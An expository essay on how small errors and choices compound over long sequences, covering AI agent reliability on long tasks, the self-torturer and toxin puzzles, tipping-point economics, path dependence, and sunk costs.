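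Small deviations can grow by a constant factor at each step. An error of 1 millimetre that grows by 10 percent per step reaches 12 centimetres after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz et al., 2025) proves that when the learned policy is simple and smooth, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system is smooth and the expert keeps it stable. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth. The two remedies in the *Action Chunking* paper are to have the robot commit to several actions at a time and to collect more varied demonstrations.

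### Do long tasks fail at a constant rate?

Language models now carry out tasks with many steps, so researchers can measure how failure depends on task length. The research organisation METR tests AI agents on tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human working time. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If so, an agent should be 80 percent reliable on tasks 0.32 times as long as its half-life, and 99 percent reliable on tasks about 1/70 as long. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50 percent of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80 percent of the time on 15-minute tasks, a ratio of 0.25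 rather than 0.32. Ord judged that his curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, which has an extra parameter.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the same curve on 50 mathematical problems that people solve by programming. Across 22 versions of AI models, the median fit was good, with an $R^2$ of 0.92 (1 is perfect). The curve fitted GPT-5.4 very closely (0.994), with a half-life of about four hours, but fitted GPT-5.1 badly (0.47). Each fit used at most six averaged points. Holmes and Schmitt also caution that such a problem often depends on one mathematical idea, so the fit is weak evidence about long chains of steps.

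By then Ord had changed his mind. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used the more flexible curve

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

where $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is lower and rises if it is higher. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Agents would then do better than the half-life predicts on very long tasks, but worse on short ones.

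That conclusion has the same problem as the mixture of safe and risky tasks above. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks differ in difficulty, the hazard can appear to fall overall whether it falls, stays constant or even rises within each task. Running each task several times helps to separate differences between tasks from luck. When Zhao did this with METR's data, no estimate clearly showed a falling hazard, and several of the strongest models seemed to have a rising one.

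Even this reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be on their own. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next step. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain was extended to 96. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Qwen3-8B received the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

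The assumption may hold better for METR's tasks than for these chains, but nobody has checked, so the current data don't settle whether agents fail at a constant rate within a task. It does seem clear that longer tasks remain harder, even for newer models. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code that simulates 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 with the coding tool Claude Code scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined much less with a different coding tool, so the decline depends at least partly on the tool.

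### Do models err more after their own errors?

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. Each turn, it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

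To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test with all the words in a single turn, GPT-5 with reasoning could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

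The effect does appear in a less artificial setting. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. They paused runs partway and inserted up to three failed commands with their error messages, without changing the household or the number of actions left. This lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting the same amount of neutral text. The gap is far larger in ordinary runs, where GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5 percent of runs without a failed command and 33.3 percent of runs with one. Most of that gap is probably because hard chores cause both failed commands and failed runs.

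A failed command produces an error message, but other mistakes may not. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they tended to skip necessary steps when no message prompted them. In the long data analyses of *LongDS-Bench* (2026), failures of memory and of tracking earlier results made up 52 percent of GPT-5.4's errors. Across the models, the most common of these failures was a step that was correct in itself but relied on an earlier wrong result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) traces 1,122 runs from their first mistake. The agent never recovered to solve the task in 69.5 percent of these runs, and it continued without correcting the mistake in 72.6 percent.

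## Small steps towards an unknown threshold

A mistake in a long task is usually a definite event, such as a car going over a cliff. But a permanent loss can also build up from many steps, none of which looks like a mistake. In 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn described an extreme case he called the puzzle of the self-torturer.

### The self-torturer

A man agrees to wear an electrical device with settings numbered 0 to 1,000. Each setting passes slightly more current through his body than the one below it. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones cause excruciating pain. Once a week he can compare all the settings. He then either stays at his current one or moves up by one and receives $10,000. He can never permanently return to a lower setting.

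The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. At any setting, he prefers to stop one higher, because he will feel no different and have $10,000 more.
2. Each week, it is rational to choose the option he prefers.
3. So it is rational to move up every week, which takes him to 1,000 in about 19 years.
4. But he would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with $10 million.

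The self-torturer in Warren Quinn's puzzle isn't impatient, his preferences don't change, and he knows what every setting of the device feels like. Even so, a series of apparently rational choices leaves him in so much pain that he would give up his whole fortune to escape it.

One reply is that the self-torturer's preferences are irrational because they are intransitive. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but also 0 to 1,000. Someone with preferences like these can lose money for nothing. Suppose Alex has $100 and prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If he pays a dollar for each swap, then after three swaps he has his original computer and $97. But this doesn't show which of his preferences the self-torturer should give up.

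Arithmetic suggests that the first premise is false. If the pain at the top outweighs $10 million and is the sum of what the 1,000 steps add, then the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm. Some steps must therefore be bad bargains, even if he can't feel which. Defenders of the puzzle deny that the total harm has to be the sum of the harms of the steps. Still, neighbouring settings can't all be alike to him, because the lowest setting he can tell apart from 0 differs in that respect from the one below it.

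Quinn himself answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, a form of resolute choice. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that a man who abandons his plan for $10,000 once will have the same reason to do so every week, and will regret where he ends up. But if he planned to stop at 200, 201 still looks better when he reaches 200, and he could just as well have planned to stop at 201. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds the plan-based answer incomplete.

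Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argue that the problem arises from having a vague goal. They compare the self-torturer to someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web. One more second online never prevents him from finishing the memo, but enough seconds will. In their view, rationality requires him to stop in time, but not at any particular second or according to a prior plan, and it permits him to pass up what would be best at a given moment. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that this may be just the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing them all does. If so, the case is a puzzle about vagueness and gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

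Most writers agree that the man should stop well before the pain becomes severe. They disagree about whether any particular step is a mistake and, if none is, what reason he has to stop.

Chrisoula Andreou's *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006) applies the puzzle to pollution. Andreou argues that environmental destruction could happen even without the conflict of interest usually used to explain it, in which each person gains from polluting while everyone shares the damage. Her example is a perfectly united community that values its health but also enjoys luxuries whose production releases carcinogens. Each additional month of production brings great benefits and no significant change in anyone's health. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) points out that long-term targets may not help much, because the reasons for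 choosing a number are often too vague to rule out a slightly higher one.

### A threshold that nobody can see

The self-torturer's pain increases gradually, and he can sample it in advance. Environmental damage may instead jump at a threshold whose position nobody knows, which makes it easier to see why a single step matters. Suppose that one of the self-torturer's 1,000 steps does $50 million worth of permanent harm, the others do none, and each is equally likely to be the harmful one. Each step then does an expected $50,000 of harm, five times what he is paid for it, so he has good reason to refuse every step even though all but one are harmless.

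Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a more general problem of this kind. At each moment a decision-maker chooses an action $x$, such as a rate of emissions, and receives the payoff

$$u(x) = \zeta x - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

which is highest at $x = \zeta$. They call this the myopic action, because it is the best choice for someone who ignores the future. Actions add up to a stock $X$ that never shrinks. While the stock is below the tipping point, there is no risk of catastrophe. Once it passes that point, the hazard jumps to $\Delta$ and stays there. A catastrophe ends all payoffs for good. The decision-maker knows only how likely each position of the tipping point is.

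Suppose first that the decision-maker knows the tipping point lies ahead. They then keep their action below $\zeta$ to delay the crossing. Guillouet and Martimort call this restraint the irreversibility effect, although unlike in the valley and forest cases, it doesn't depend on expecting to learn anything. Each unit of action uses up the same amount of the room left before the tipping point, and earlier payoffs count for more, so the best plan is to start with a relatively high action and reduce it over time. After the crossing, the action jumps to $\zeta$, because restraint can no longer lower the hazard.

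Everything that follows assumes that acting after crossing the threshold does no further damage, so a decision-maker who is sure of having crossed has nothing left to protect. It also assumes that an action of zero yields a payoff of zero, the same as life after a catastrophe, so stopping for good is never attractive. The decision-maker slows down but always crosses in the end. The self-torturer is in a better position because he can stop and keep his money.

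### Survival as good news

If the decision-maker can't tell whether it has crossed, the only evidence is that no catastrophe has happened yet. Let $b$ be the initial probability of having crossed and $h$ the hazard per period if so. After $n$ quiet periods without any further steps, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_n = \frac{b(1-h)^n}{b(1-h)^n + (1-b)}$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $h = 0.1$, an agent on the wrong side of the threshold survives five periods with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$, while one on the safe side certainly survives. After five quiet periods, the probability of having crossed is therefore 0.295/(0.295 + 0.5), or about 37 percent. It falls below 5 percent after 28 quiet periods, or after 293 if the hazard is only 1 percent. Quiet periods are therefore weak evidence of safety when the hazard is low.

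This calculation assumes that the agent stands still. Suppose instead that it takes another step at the start of each period, with a 5 percent chance of crossing if the threshold is still ahead. Each quiet period lowers the probability that the agent has already crossed, but the next step raises it by almost as much. After five quiet periods, the probability is still 49 percent, and it never falls below 47 percent however long the quiet lasts.

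Two agents with the same stock can therefore have different beliefs. If one built up its stock long ago and has barely added to it since, its survival is good evidence that the threshold is still ahead. If the other reached the same level last month, its survival is almost no evidence of this. The best action depends on both the stock and the belief.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of technology adoption, years without a disaster made society bolder. Here they make the decision-maker more cautious, because they are evidence that the tipping point may still be ahead and that there is still something to protect. Guillouet and Martimort call this the pseudo-learning effect.

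Their numerical example has a myopic action of 2, a discount rate of 1 percent and a hazard rate of 1 after crossing, so that a catastrophe follows after one unit of time on average. The tipping point is either at 0, and thus already behind, or at 10. One decision-maker initially gives a 90 percent probability to having crossed, and another knows that the tipping point is at 10. Their formulas give these actions, as long as no catastrophe happens:

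| Time | First decision-maker's probability of having crossed | First decision-maker's action | Action if the tipping point is known to be at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.85 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.45 |

At first, the uncertain decision-maker acts almost as if it had nothing left to protect. By time 5, its survival has nearly ruled out an earlier crossing of the threshold, and its action has fallen by almost three quarters. By time 10, the two decision-makers hold practically the same belief, but the uncertain one has to be more careful because it has used 7.7 of the 10 units, compared with 5.2 for the other.

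The pattern is different when the tipping point could be anywhere between zero and some upper limit. As the stock approaches the limit, the decision-maker becomes almost sure that it has already crossed the tipping point and raises its action back towards the myopic level. Guillouet and Martimort call this the end-of-support effect. They also find that, under some technical conditions, shifting a little probability towards nearer tipping points lowers the best action at the start.

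### When crossing is visible or the harm is delayed

In other models, the decision-maker notices a crossing immediately. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel have studied such cases since the 1990s. We can compare the two situations through the best action at each level of the stock. If crossing is invisible, it is

$$\sigma(X) = \zeta + V'(X) + \frac{Z'(X)}{Z(X)}\big(V(X) - \varphi(X)\big)$$

where $V$ is the expected value of continuing, $Z$ the probability of having survived to that level of the stock, and $\varphi$ what the same plan would be worth if the tipping point were already behind. If crossing is visible, the best action is

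$$\sigma(X) = \zeta + V'(X) - \frac{f(X)}{1-F(X)}\big(V(X) - V_\infty\big)$$

where $V$ is now the value of continuing in this case. $F(X)$ is the probability that the tipping point lies below $X$, $f$ is its density, and $V_\infty$ is the value of acting myopically after the crossing. In both formulas, $V'(X)$ reflects the irreversibility effect. The last term in the second formula is the rate at which another unit of stock would reveal a crossing, times the value lost when it does. When nothing reveals the crossing, the decision-maker counts the fall in its chance of survival instead.

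The difference is greatest near the upper limit. A decision-maker who would have noticed a crossing knows the tipping point must be just ahead, and so holds back strongly until the last moment. One who wouldn't have noticed believes the crossing has probably already happened, and relaxes. Close to the limit, better information also makes the decision-maker better off.

Being able to observe how a system responds doesn't remove the need for caution. In Tsur and Zemel's work on groundwater, where crossing an uncertain threshold causes irreversible damage, uncertainty leads to more conservative use and can even make it best to stop extraction. Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger model policymakers who learn about a climate tipping point by observing the system's response. Guillouet and Martimort report that Lemoine and Traeger found that the risk of tipping substantially raises the best carbon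 tax.

In a third kind of model, a catastrophe comes some time after the step that causes it. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, assume that reaching an untried level of the stock may trigger a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay, so at any moment past steps may already have triggered one that has yet to arrive. They call this possibility the legacy of the past and show how to measure it from prior beliefs and the history of the stock. They also find that the best policy may be to stop trying new levels and start again later.

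Pausing after a step might help an agent learn whether it has triggered a catastrophe. Suppose a step has a 10 percent chance of triggering a catastrophe, which then has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each later year. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the probability that the step triggered one falls to 3.5 percent. An agent that takes five more steps during those years will know much less about whether it is safe.

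In an earlier version, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, Liski and Salanié (2019) found that a history of rapid increase leads to more caution and less total experimentation. This looks like the opposite of the result in the table above, where a decision-maker who had probably crossed the threshold acted boldly. But the models differ in that, in Liski and Salanié's, the stock itself affects well-being and the decision-maker can reduce it. Whether a probable crossing is a reason for restraint therefore depends on what restraint can still achieve.

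### Successors and caps on early action

A decision-maker who tracks the stock and updates their beliefs correctly has no reason to abandon the best plan later. But a climate plan has to last through many governments, and those in office may know how much carbon is in the atmosphere without drawing the right conclusions from how it got there.

Martimort and Guillouet (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, consider decision-makers who base their choices only on the current stock and can commit only for a moment. Today's decision-maker wants later ones to keep their actions low, because this improves the chance of surviving to enjoy later payoffs. But the later ones reconsider the plan and choose higher actions. A possible remedy is a cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed period, such as the four-year ban on genetically modified crops that Switzerland adopted in 2017.

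If decision-makers know where the tipping point is, or notice when they cross it, a cap on their actions only postpones benefits, since they would follow the best plan anyway. If they can't tell when they cross it, a cap can help when an early crossing is unlikely, because the tipping point then seems far away and they would otherwise start with actions that are too high.

*Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) gives a different argument for caps. A constitution can't specify the right action for every possible history, so the choice is left to a succession of officeholders. Each sees the current stock but ignores the evidence from past survival, and so starts with the same probability $p$ that the tipping point has already been passed. In the 50 percent example above, an institution that remembered the past and took no further steps would lower its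 estimate to 37 percent after five quiet periods, 26 percent after ten and 11 percent after twenty, while each of these officeholders would start again at 50 percent.

Such officeholders are too pessimistic, which in this model makes them reckless. They think it is probably too late for restraint and therefore act too boldly at the start. Let $q$ be the probability that a well-informed planner would assign at the outset. If $p$ is higher than $q$, the best brief regulation at the start is

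$$x^r = \sigma^*(0) + \frac{p-q}{1-p}\big(W'(0) - \varphi'(0)\big)$$

where $\sigma^*(0)$ is what the first officeholder would choose freely, $W$ is the value that officeholders expect from continuing, and $\varphi$ is what their policy would be worth if the tipping point were already behind. Guillouet and Martimort prove that the last bracket is negative, which makes the regulation a cap, if the tipping point that may still lie ahead is either close enough or far enough away. They don't settle the cases in between. If officeholders are too optimistic instead, with $p$ below $q$, the same formula can call for a minimum level of action.

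A cap like this is a second-best institution, useful only because the best arrangement isn't available. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that independent agencies with long horizons, which preserve what earlier officeholders learned, would have less need for blunt caps. They also think several tipping points would strengthen the case for early limits, because a complete plan would be even harder to write. But the argument from pessimism might then weaken, since an officeholder who believes one threshold has been crossed would still have reason to avoid crossing the next.

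Poor information can also make deciders too cautious. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort 2024), an earlier version of their main paper, considers successors who see the stock but can't detect whether a predecessor departed from the expected policy. If successors could observe an unusually high action, they would think it more likely that the tipping point had passed and would act more boldly, which would be right if it had passed. Without this adjustment, a high action is less attractive, so every decider holds back more. Low past actions then make a crossing seem unlikely, which seems to justify continued restraint.

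This excess caution may do little harm, since several simulations by Guillouet and Martimort suggested no significant loss of welfare. The paths with and without observation differed mainly at early dates and were very close afterwards. They provide the simulation results only on request, so it is hard to judge how far the finding extends. The finding also concerns deciders who are too cautious, so the forgetful officeholders' boldness might reduce welfare more.

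## Path dependence and the weight of past commitments

Past emissions constrain every later government because nobody can take them back. Earlier choices can also constrain an agent less drastically. They may have removed an option, as when a town has demolished its railway station, or made switching more expensive, as when a company has trained all its staff on one system. Or the agent may only have decided on a plan, while every option remains open and no harder to take than before.

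An agent that considers only future outcomes automatically accounts for lost options and switching costs, since both change what it can still gain. A past resolution does not change what the agent can gain, so it is harder to see why it should affect the agent's choice.

### Path dependence

A process is path-dependent if early choices or accidents determine which outcomes it can later reach, or how likely they are. The simplest model is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

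After two draws, the urn is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 red, each with probability 1/3. After 100 draws, every possible number of red draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The share of red balls always settles towards a fixed value, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Although the rules favour neither colour, there is a 40 percent chance that one ends up with more than four fifths of the urn.

Early draws from the urn matter far more than late ones. The first draw moves the share of red from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3, and the colour drawn has a 75 percent chance of being the long-run majority. The hundredth draw moves the share by less than one percentage point. An urn that was 80 percent red would have become so by chance, though someone who came across it might look for something special about red.

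The urn process involves no choices, but in 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a similar process in which people choose between two technologies. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Suppose half of all buyers initially value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Buyers arrive in random order, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value.

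At first, each buyer chooses the technology they prefer. But once A is five adopters ahead, its lead is worth 2.5, which outweighs the difference in taste of 2, so even buyers who would have preferred B choose A, and the market is locked in. Lock-in to one technology or the other is certain to happen eventually, and with these numbers it takes 25 purchases on average. When A is three adopters ahead, it already has an 80 percent chance of becoming the locked-in technology. Without increasing returns, the two technologies would share the market.

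The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone after that. The buyer who follows 100 others gets 20 from A, but would have got 34 from B if the others had all chosen it. B is still on sale, but it is a bad choice for anyone who makes it alone.

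### The keyboard and the remedy

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David gave the standard real-world example of path dependence, the Qwerty keyboard. The layout dates from the 1870s, when a good arrangement of letters helped keep the typebars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, offices bought machines to suit the typists, and new typists learned the layout that offices used. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but almost nobody switched, even though David cited US Navy tests in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

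Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence in 1990 and found it poor. The Navy tests compared typists badly, and Dvorak, then a naval officer, seems to have been involved in them. In a 1956 test for the US government, typists who stayed with Qwerty improved faster with further practice than those who had retrained. Liebowitz and Margolis added that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have profited from it.

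Their more general objection is that lock-in is a mistake only if somebody could have foreseen and remedied it at an acceptable cost. Otherwise the outcome may be regrettable with hindsight, but nobody chose badly. Arthur's second example shows what a remedy would take. If a company owned B and knew how fast it would improve, it could pay the first buyer 6 to choose B, the second 5.7, and so on. After 20 buyers and a total of 63, B's payoff would equal A's, and one more buyer choosing B would put it ahead. The company could earn the 63 back from later customers. But if nobody owns B, or nobody knows that B improves faster, nobody will pay the early buyers to choose it.

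The criticism of the keyboard evidence seems right. Qwerty shows that a standard can persist for a century, but not that a much better one lost. The general objection is fair as a test of whether anyone is to blame. It is less useful to an agent that has to choose now, because a lock-in that nobody could foresee is still a loss. Such an agent may have reason to keep both technologies in use until it knows more, for the option value.

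### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

An agent that has resolved on a plan but not bound itself to it may later prefer something else. The naive, sophisticated and resolute approaches open to Ulysses differ on what it should then do. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) compares them on a decision tree that Hammond used in 1976. A man is considering whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and he would least like to become an addict. But if he starts, he will come to prefer carrying on. Let his present utilities be 10 for taking the drug and stopping, 7 for never starting and 0 for addiction.

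- A naive chooser starts, planning to stop, but then carries on and ends up with 0.
- A sophisticated chooser foresees this, compares 7 with 0 and never starts.
- A resolute chooser starts, stops as planned although by then he would rather not, and gets 10.

The resolute chooser does best if he can do what he resolved to do. If the craving is too strong for that, he was a naive chooser who had more confidence in his plan.

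A sequence of choices can go wrong even if the agent's preferences never change. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, uses the biblical story of Abraham, whom God tells to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome assumes that submitting to God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. If two options were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course, and she still can't when a seventh day improves the holiday.

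Since neither option is better, Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain. At its foot he faces the same two values, so he may just as reasonably turn back. But then he has damaged his son's trust for nothing, which is clearly worse than never having set out. Each decision is defensible by itself, but together they lead to an outcome worse than one he could have had.

Foresight helped the sophisticated chooser avoid the drug, but it doesn't help Abraham. He can't predict what he will do at the foot of the mountain, because his preferences will permit either choice. He could avoid the bad outcome by sticking to his first decision. According to the business school IESE, Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie suggest that people with incomplete preferences often stick with an earlier choice too, for the sake of consistency, and that this can be rational.

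In Abraham's case, however, the advice is disturbing, because once he has set out, keeping to his decision means killing Isaac. He can no longer get the better outcome of having stayed at home, so that outcome can't be a reason to go on unless the past matters in itself.

### Whether a plan gives a reason

Michael Bratman's case for resolute choice starts from the fact that people are planners. Plans let them carry out projects that take months and coordinate with others, but people lose these benefits if they reconsider their plans whenever their preferences shift. He concludes that people are under a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further. In their view, a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that best serves its concerns overall, which includes some resoluteness, even when another action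 would serve those concerns better.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, tests this view. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would arrive hours before the time for drinking.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person is paid a million dollars if they intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make them ill for a day. The payment depends only on the intention, not on whether they drink. Most people would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But someone who always picks the best available action knows that they will have nothing to gain by drinking tomorrow afternoon, so they won't drink. Because they know this, they can't sincerely intend to. A resolute person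 can form the intention and carry it out, and gets a million dollars and a day of illness. Gauthier and McClennen therefore hold that it is rational to drink.

The obvious objection is that by the afternoon the money is either in the account or it isn't, so drinking would only cause illness. More generally, a plan seems to give no reason for acting once its purpose is gone. If deciding to do something created a reason to do it, people could make any foolish act reasonable by deciding on it. Broome therefore denies that intentions are reasons. He thinks rationality requires people either to act on an intention or to give it up, and that they are free to give it up.

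According to the encyclopedia, philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should stop before the pain becomes unbearable, but there is no such agreement that anyone should drink the toxin. The difference may be that stopping still serves the purpose of the self-torturer's plan. Bratman has since moved away from the idea that resolute people act against their present preferences, and now suggests that there may be rational pressure to change those preferences instead.

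The defence of resoluteness is strongest when the agent has only come to want something else, and weakest when it has learned something new. If the man with the drug discovers while taking it that stopping suddenly would kill him, he shouldn't stop suddenly just because he planned to. Neither Bratman's pressure nor common sense requires him to, since something is now wrong with the plan. The two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, because people who want to abandon a plan are good at finding new reasons to do so.

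Hey and Lotito used gambles to test which kind of chooser people are. In one of their decision trees, a player has a 75 percent chance of getting nothing and a 25 percent chance of reaching a choice between £30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of £50. Before starting, the player can instead take a gamble that pays £31 with a probability of 25 percent and £1 otherwise.

Suppose someone would take the certain £30 if she reached the choice, but at the start prefers a 20 percent chance of £50 to either of the other gambles. If she is naive, she enters, planning to go for the £50, and then takes the £30. With the same luck, the alternative gamble would have paid her £1 more in every case. If she is sophisticated, she takes the alternative gamble at the start, and if she is resolute, she enters and goes for the £50. This conflict can't arise for someone who maximises expected utility, because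 the 25 percent chance of reaching the choice scales both options down equally.

Fifty students at the University of York played 12 such trees and also bid for the right to play them. Hey and Lotito fitted a model of each type to each student's choices and bids. The naive model fitted best for 25 students, the resolute one for 20 and the sophisticated one for only 5. The distinction matters only for students who don't maximise expected utility. Among the 28 who probably didn't, the numbers were 15, 12 and 1, in the same order. These results count against the assumption, common among economists, that people with inconsistent preferences are sophisticated.

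The exact shares probably depend on the task. The students had 15 minutes to study each set of four trees, and Hey and Lotito suspect that this helped them form plans and keep to them. In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) had people divide a sum of money in two stages, with a chance event in between. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated and few were naive.

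### Whether sunk costs should count

A sunk cost is one the agent has already paid and can't recover. People honour sunk costs when they continue with something only because of what they have put into it. Economics textbooks call this a fallacy. Bass, in *Sunk Costs*, illustrates the reasoning with an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A couple are halfway to a resort where they have paid a nonrefundable $100 deposit. Both feel unwell and would have a better weekend at home, but they don't want to waste the money.

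Suppose another couple is in the same place, with the same feelings and prospects, but paid no deposit and started with $100 less. They should obviously turn back. The two couples have the same money and the same options from here on, so the first couple should turn back as well. We can construct a parallel case like this for any sunk cost. If the weekend is worth 40 units of utility at the resort and 60 at home, subtracting 100 from both for the deposit still leaves home ahead by 20.

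Bass thinks this argument proves too much. Suppose a man promises to collect a neighbour's post, then falls ill and becomes indifferent between doing it and not doing it, even after allowing for the neighbour's annoyance. Now suppose he has the same prospects but never promised. By the same reasoning, the promise should make no difference, which few people believe. One could reply that he values being someone who keeps promises, and would no longer be one if he left the post uncollected. But the couple could equally say that they value being people who honour sunk costs. Expected utility theory puts no limits on what an agent may care about, so it gives no grounds for accepting one reply and rejecting the other. Bass concludes that the theory is incomplete, not that the couple should drive on.

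#### Redeeming the past

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends some instances of honouring sunk costs in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). People often want the sacrifices of others not to have been in vain, and whether they were can depend on what happens now. If villagers died building half of a flood wall, those who finish it can make it true that the dead helped to save the village. Kelly calls such actions redemptive. According to *Sunk cost fallacy* (2020), he asks readers to imagine knowing exactly how every option will turn out. The past is then no use as evidence, but it can still matter to what one should do.

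Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* extends the idea to one's own past. A lawyer who once struggled with addiction can choose between two equally good jobs, one of which is helping young people with the same problem. That job would turn his worst years into something useful. On this view, a past investment is truly sunk only if nothing the agent can still do would make a noteworthy difference to its value. The price of an unwanted concert ticket is sunk in this sense, and Kauppinen agrees that it is irrational to go because of it.

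Brian Weatherson (2004), in a post also called *Sunk Costs*, objects that Kelly needs a theory of which past actions are worth redeeming. The Boston Red Sox once paid $5 million for a baseball player who then could hardly hit the ball, and playing him every day did not redeem the purchase.

Caring about redeeming past losses can also lead to escalation. Suppose a project would be worth 50 if it succeeded, and each attempt costs 10 and has a 10 percent chance of success. An attempt is then worth only 5, so nobody should begin. But if people have already lost 120 on the project, and success would redeem half of all past losses, the next attempt is worth 0.1 × (50 + 60) = 11, and they should make it. If it fails, their losses rise to 130 and the case for another attempt is stronger, so they will continue until they succeed. Wars sometimes continue on reasoning of this kind. Kelly's argument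 shows that it can be coherent to care about redemption, but anyone who does needs to limit how much it counts.

#### Making oneself intelligible

In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody starts from a puzzle about when people feel pressure to honor sunk costs. Someone who has bought a $100 opera ticket and no longer feels like going may still feel some pressure to go. But someone who has rented an expensive raincoat for a camping trip feels no pressure to wear it in the sunshine, and nobody burns down a house to use the fire insurance.

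Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell a believable and flattering story about what they did. Someone who buys an opera ticket and stays at home is clearly worse off than if they had never bought it, either because their preferences changed or because they lost a bet on how they would feel. Going to the opera hides this because nobody else can see that they would rather be at home, whereas wearing a raincoat on a sunny day hides nothing because everyone can see the weather. People depend on others choosing them as partners, and others look for partners who are predictable and successful. Doody suggests that people have therefore come to care about such stories for their own sake over time, and it isn't irrational to act on what one cares about.

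One objection is that this changes the subject. If unused opera tickets exploded, it would be rational to use them, but to avoid the explosion, not because of the money spent. Doody answers that the spending and the reason to go are much more closely linked here, because having paid for the ticket is what makes staying at home look like a failure. He concedes that if "honouring sunk costs" means being moved by the expense alone, his argument doesn't defend it, but he doubts that anyone does that. He also accepts that the textbooks are right about an agent who only wants to make money.

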